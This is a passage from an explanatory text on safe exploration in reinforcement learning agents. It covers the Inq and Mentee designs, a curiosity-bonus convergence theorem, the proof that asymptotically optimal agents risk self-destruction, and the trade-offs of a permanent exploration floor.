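The third design is Inq, the agent from Cohen and colleagues' 2019 paper, which explores with probability proportional to its expected information gain, up to a cap. It considers expeditions of every length $m$ and follows each with probability at most $1/(m^2(m+1))$ per step. It decides again at every step because committing to long expeditions would repeatedly ruin its expected reward. For a ten-step expedition the cap is 1/1,100 per step, so the chance of deliberately completing one is at most about one in $10^{30}$. Inq has the strongest guarantee of the three designs, that its shortfall itself goes to zero with probability 1, but we can infer little from this about its performance over any realistic length of time.

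All three guarantees require the true environment to be in the hypothesis class. This is a mild condition if the class contains every computable environment, but no computer can run Inq with that class. With a small class, these agents can fail in the ways described earlier. The agent that is wrongly certain of a 75% payout rate has about a hundred-millionth of a bit left to learn after its 100 pulls, so it would almost stop exploring under the rules of BayesExp or Inq.

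### How much curiosity is enough?

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, prove a guarantee for agents that add a bonus for information. Their agent chooses the action $x$ with the largest

$$\beta_t\, I(\Theta;O\mid x)-\mathbb E[h_t(O)\mid x]$$

Here $I$ is the expected information gain, $h_t$ is the agent's own estimate of how bad an outcome is, and $\beta_t$ is its curiosity. If three conditions hold, the expected belief in wrong hypotheses falls to $\epsilon$ or less within

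$$T=\frac{\bar\beta\,H_0}{A\,\epsilon}$$

steps, where $H_0$ is the entropy of the prior, $\bar\beta$ is the highest curiosity used and $A$ measures how well the outcomes separate the truth from the alternatives. The hypothesis class must be a discrete list that includes the truth.

The conditions are that $H_0$ is finite, that $A$ is positive, and that curiosity is sufficient. Curiosity is sufficient when, for at least one action, the information bonus is at least as large as the expected badness of the outcome. Suppose badness is 1 minus the reward. An agent that gives the risky arm a 20% chance of being good then needs a $\beta$ of at least 5.3 per bit, while an agent that gives it a one-in-a-million chance needs about 950,000. A bad prior therefore makes the required curiosity much larger, and the agent can't tell from its own beliefs that it needs so much.

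The condition on $A$ is also restrictive, because it requires the wrong hypotheses to predict worse outcomes, on average, than the truth does. This holds if the risky arm is good but fails if it is bad. As the agent becomes certain, its expected information gain approaches zero, so $\beta$ must keep growing unless the estimated badness shrinks too. Li and colleagues' theorem explains how curiosity can overcome early pessimism, but it doesn't cover a misspecified model.

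### The danger of trying everything

Cohen and colleagues also prove in their 2020 paper that asymptotic optimality can be fatal. They consider agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance, and they assume that no course of action in the true environment brings nearly maximal reward for ever. Under this "No Heaven" assumption, an agent with the strong guarantee will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or eventually stop having recurring opportunities to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent able to act freely in the real world could nearly always find a way to destroy itself.

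The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose a situation keeps recurring, and the agent tries some plan in it only five times. Imagine another environment that is identical except that the sixth attempt brings maximal reward for ever. This environment is computable, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well there too. But an agent that never makes the sixth attempt can't tell the two environments apart, and it misses the maximal reward. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try the plan infinitely often. The dogmatic prior reverses this construction, using an imagined environment where trying anything new brings minimal reward for ever to keep the agent from exploring.

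If a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts and zero chance of surviving unlimited attempts. Lowering the rate of exploration only postpones the agent's destruction. An agent that tries the plan with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ makes about 14 attempts in the first million steps, but it never stops trying the plan.

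The delay matters in practice, however. With a 1% risk per attempt, that agent has about an 87% chance of surviving the first million steps. The theorem gives no timescale, and it matters little where destruction is impossible. A designer could also exclude the imagined heavens from the hypothesis class, just as a person can rule out being able to fly without jumping off a roof. But the model is misspecified if the designer excludes a possibility that turns out to be true, so this protection depends on the designer's knowledge.

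Asymptotic optimality is also a weak reason to accept such a risk. An agent that destroys itself on the first step counts as asymptotically optimal, because no other choice would do better from then on.

### Exploring with a mentor

Researchers have proposed several ways to explore more safely, including practising in a simulation, avoiding actions with a bad worst case, and taking only actions that the agent can probably undo. In the last two, the agent relies on its model to recognise danger. Cohen and colleagues instead let someone else explore. Their agent, Mentee, usually takes the action with the highest expected reward. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand control to a mentor, who might be a person or a trusted existing program.

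Mentee's expected reward provably ends up at least matching the mentor's, and the probability that Mentee hands over control goes to zero. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's way of acting are among Mentee's hypotheses, and that Mentee doesn't become ever more farsighted.

Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that carried a permanent penalty of 30 points per step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and its own mentor, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. This was an easy test of safety because the mentor knew where every trap was.

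Mentee can still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises wrongly from what it has seen. Cohen and colleagues would rather have the mentor block dangerous actions when the mentor can recognise the danger. They doubt that mentors always can, since a person may avoid a complicated, dangerous sequence of actions only because it would never occur to them. In an earlier design by Kosoy, the agent takes an action only after seeing the mentor take it in the same state. This works in environments with a limited number of fully visible states, but not where the agent keeps meeting new situations.

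### What a permanent floor would cost

An exploration floor, a minimum rate at which an agent tries other actions whatever it believes, can produce the data that a predictive check needs. If the seller who always charges 4 occasionally tried a price of 6, it would sell 3 on average instead of the 2 it expects, and a sequential test would eventually reject its model. The test is still necessary, because a seller choosing between two wrong demand curves stays stuck if all it does is explore at random.

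An agent with a bad prior can learn from forced exploration by applying Bayes' rule directly to the new data. Suppose the gambler who gives the risky arm a one-in-a-million chance of being good must pull it in 1% of rounds. If the arm is good, the gambler needs about 26 pulls, or about 2,600 rounds, to change its mind, and in a game of 10,000 rounds it then gains roughly 1,850 in reward. If the arm is bad, the forced pulls lose 25 in reward. The requirement is therefore worthwhile if more than about 1.3% of such arms are good. The gambler would never agree to it, because its prior puts the chance far lower, so the decision depends on how far the designer trusts that prior.

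With a floor of $1/t$, the gambler would lose only about 2.4 over the same game if the arm is bad. But if the arm is good, the gambler would need more than 100 billion rounds to pull it 26 times. Cohen and colleagues add that random exploration with a falling probability can miss events that become rarer over time, however slowly the probability falls.

These losses are small because a bad pull loses only 0.25 on average. If the risky action instead had a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent, a 1% floor would lead to its destruction after about 100,000 rounds on average. Designers want curiosity to fade because of risks like this. A designer could apply the floor only to actions whose effects the agent can undo and leave the rest to a mentor, but someone must then decide which actions are reversible. If the agent uses its own model to decide, an error in the model can lead it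 into a trap or keep it from taking the action that would have exposed the error.
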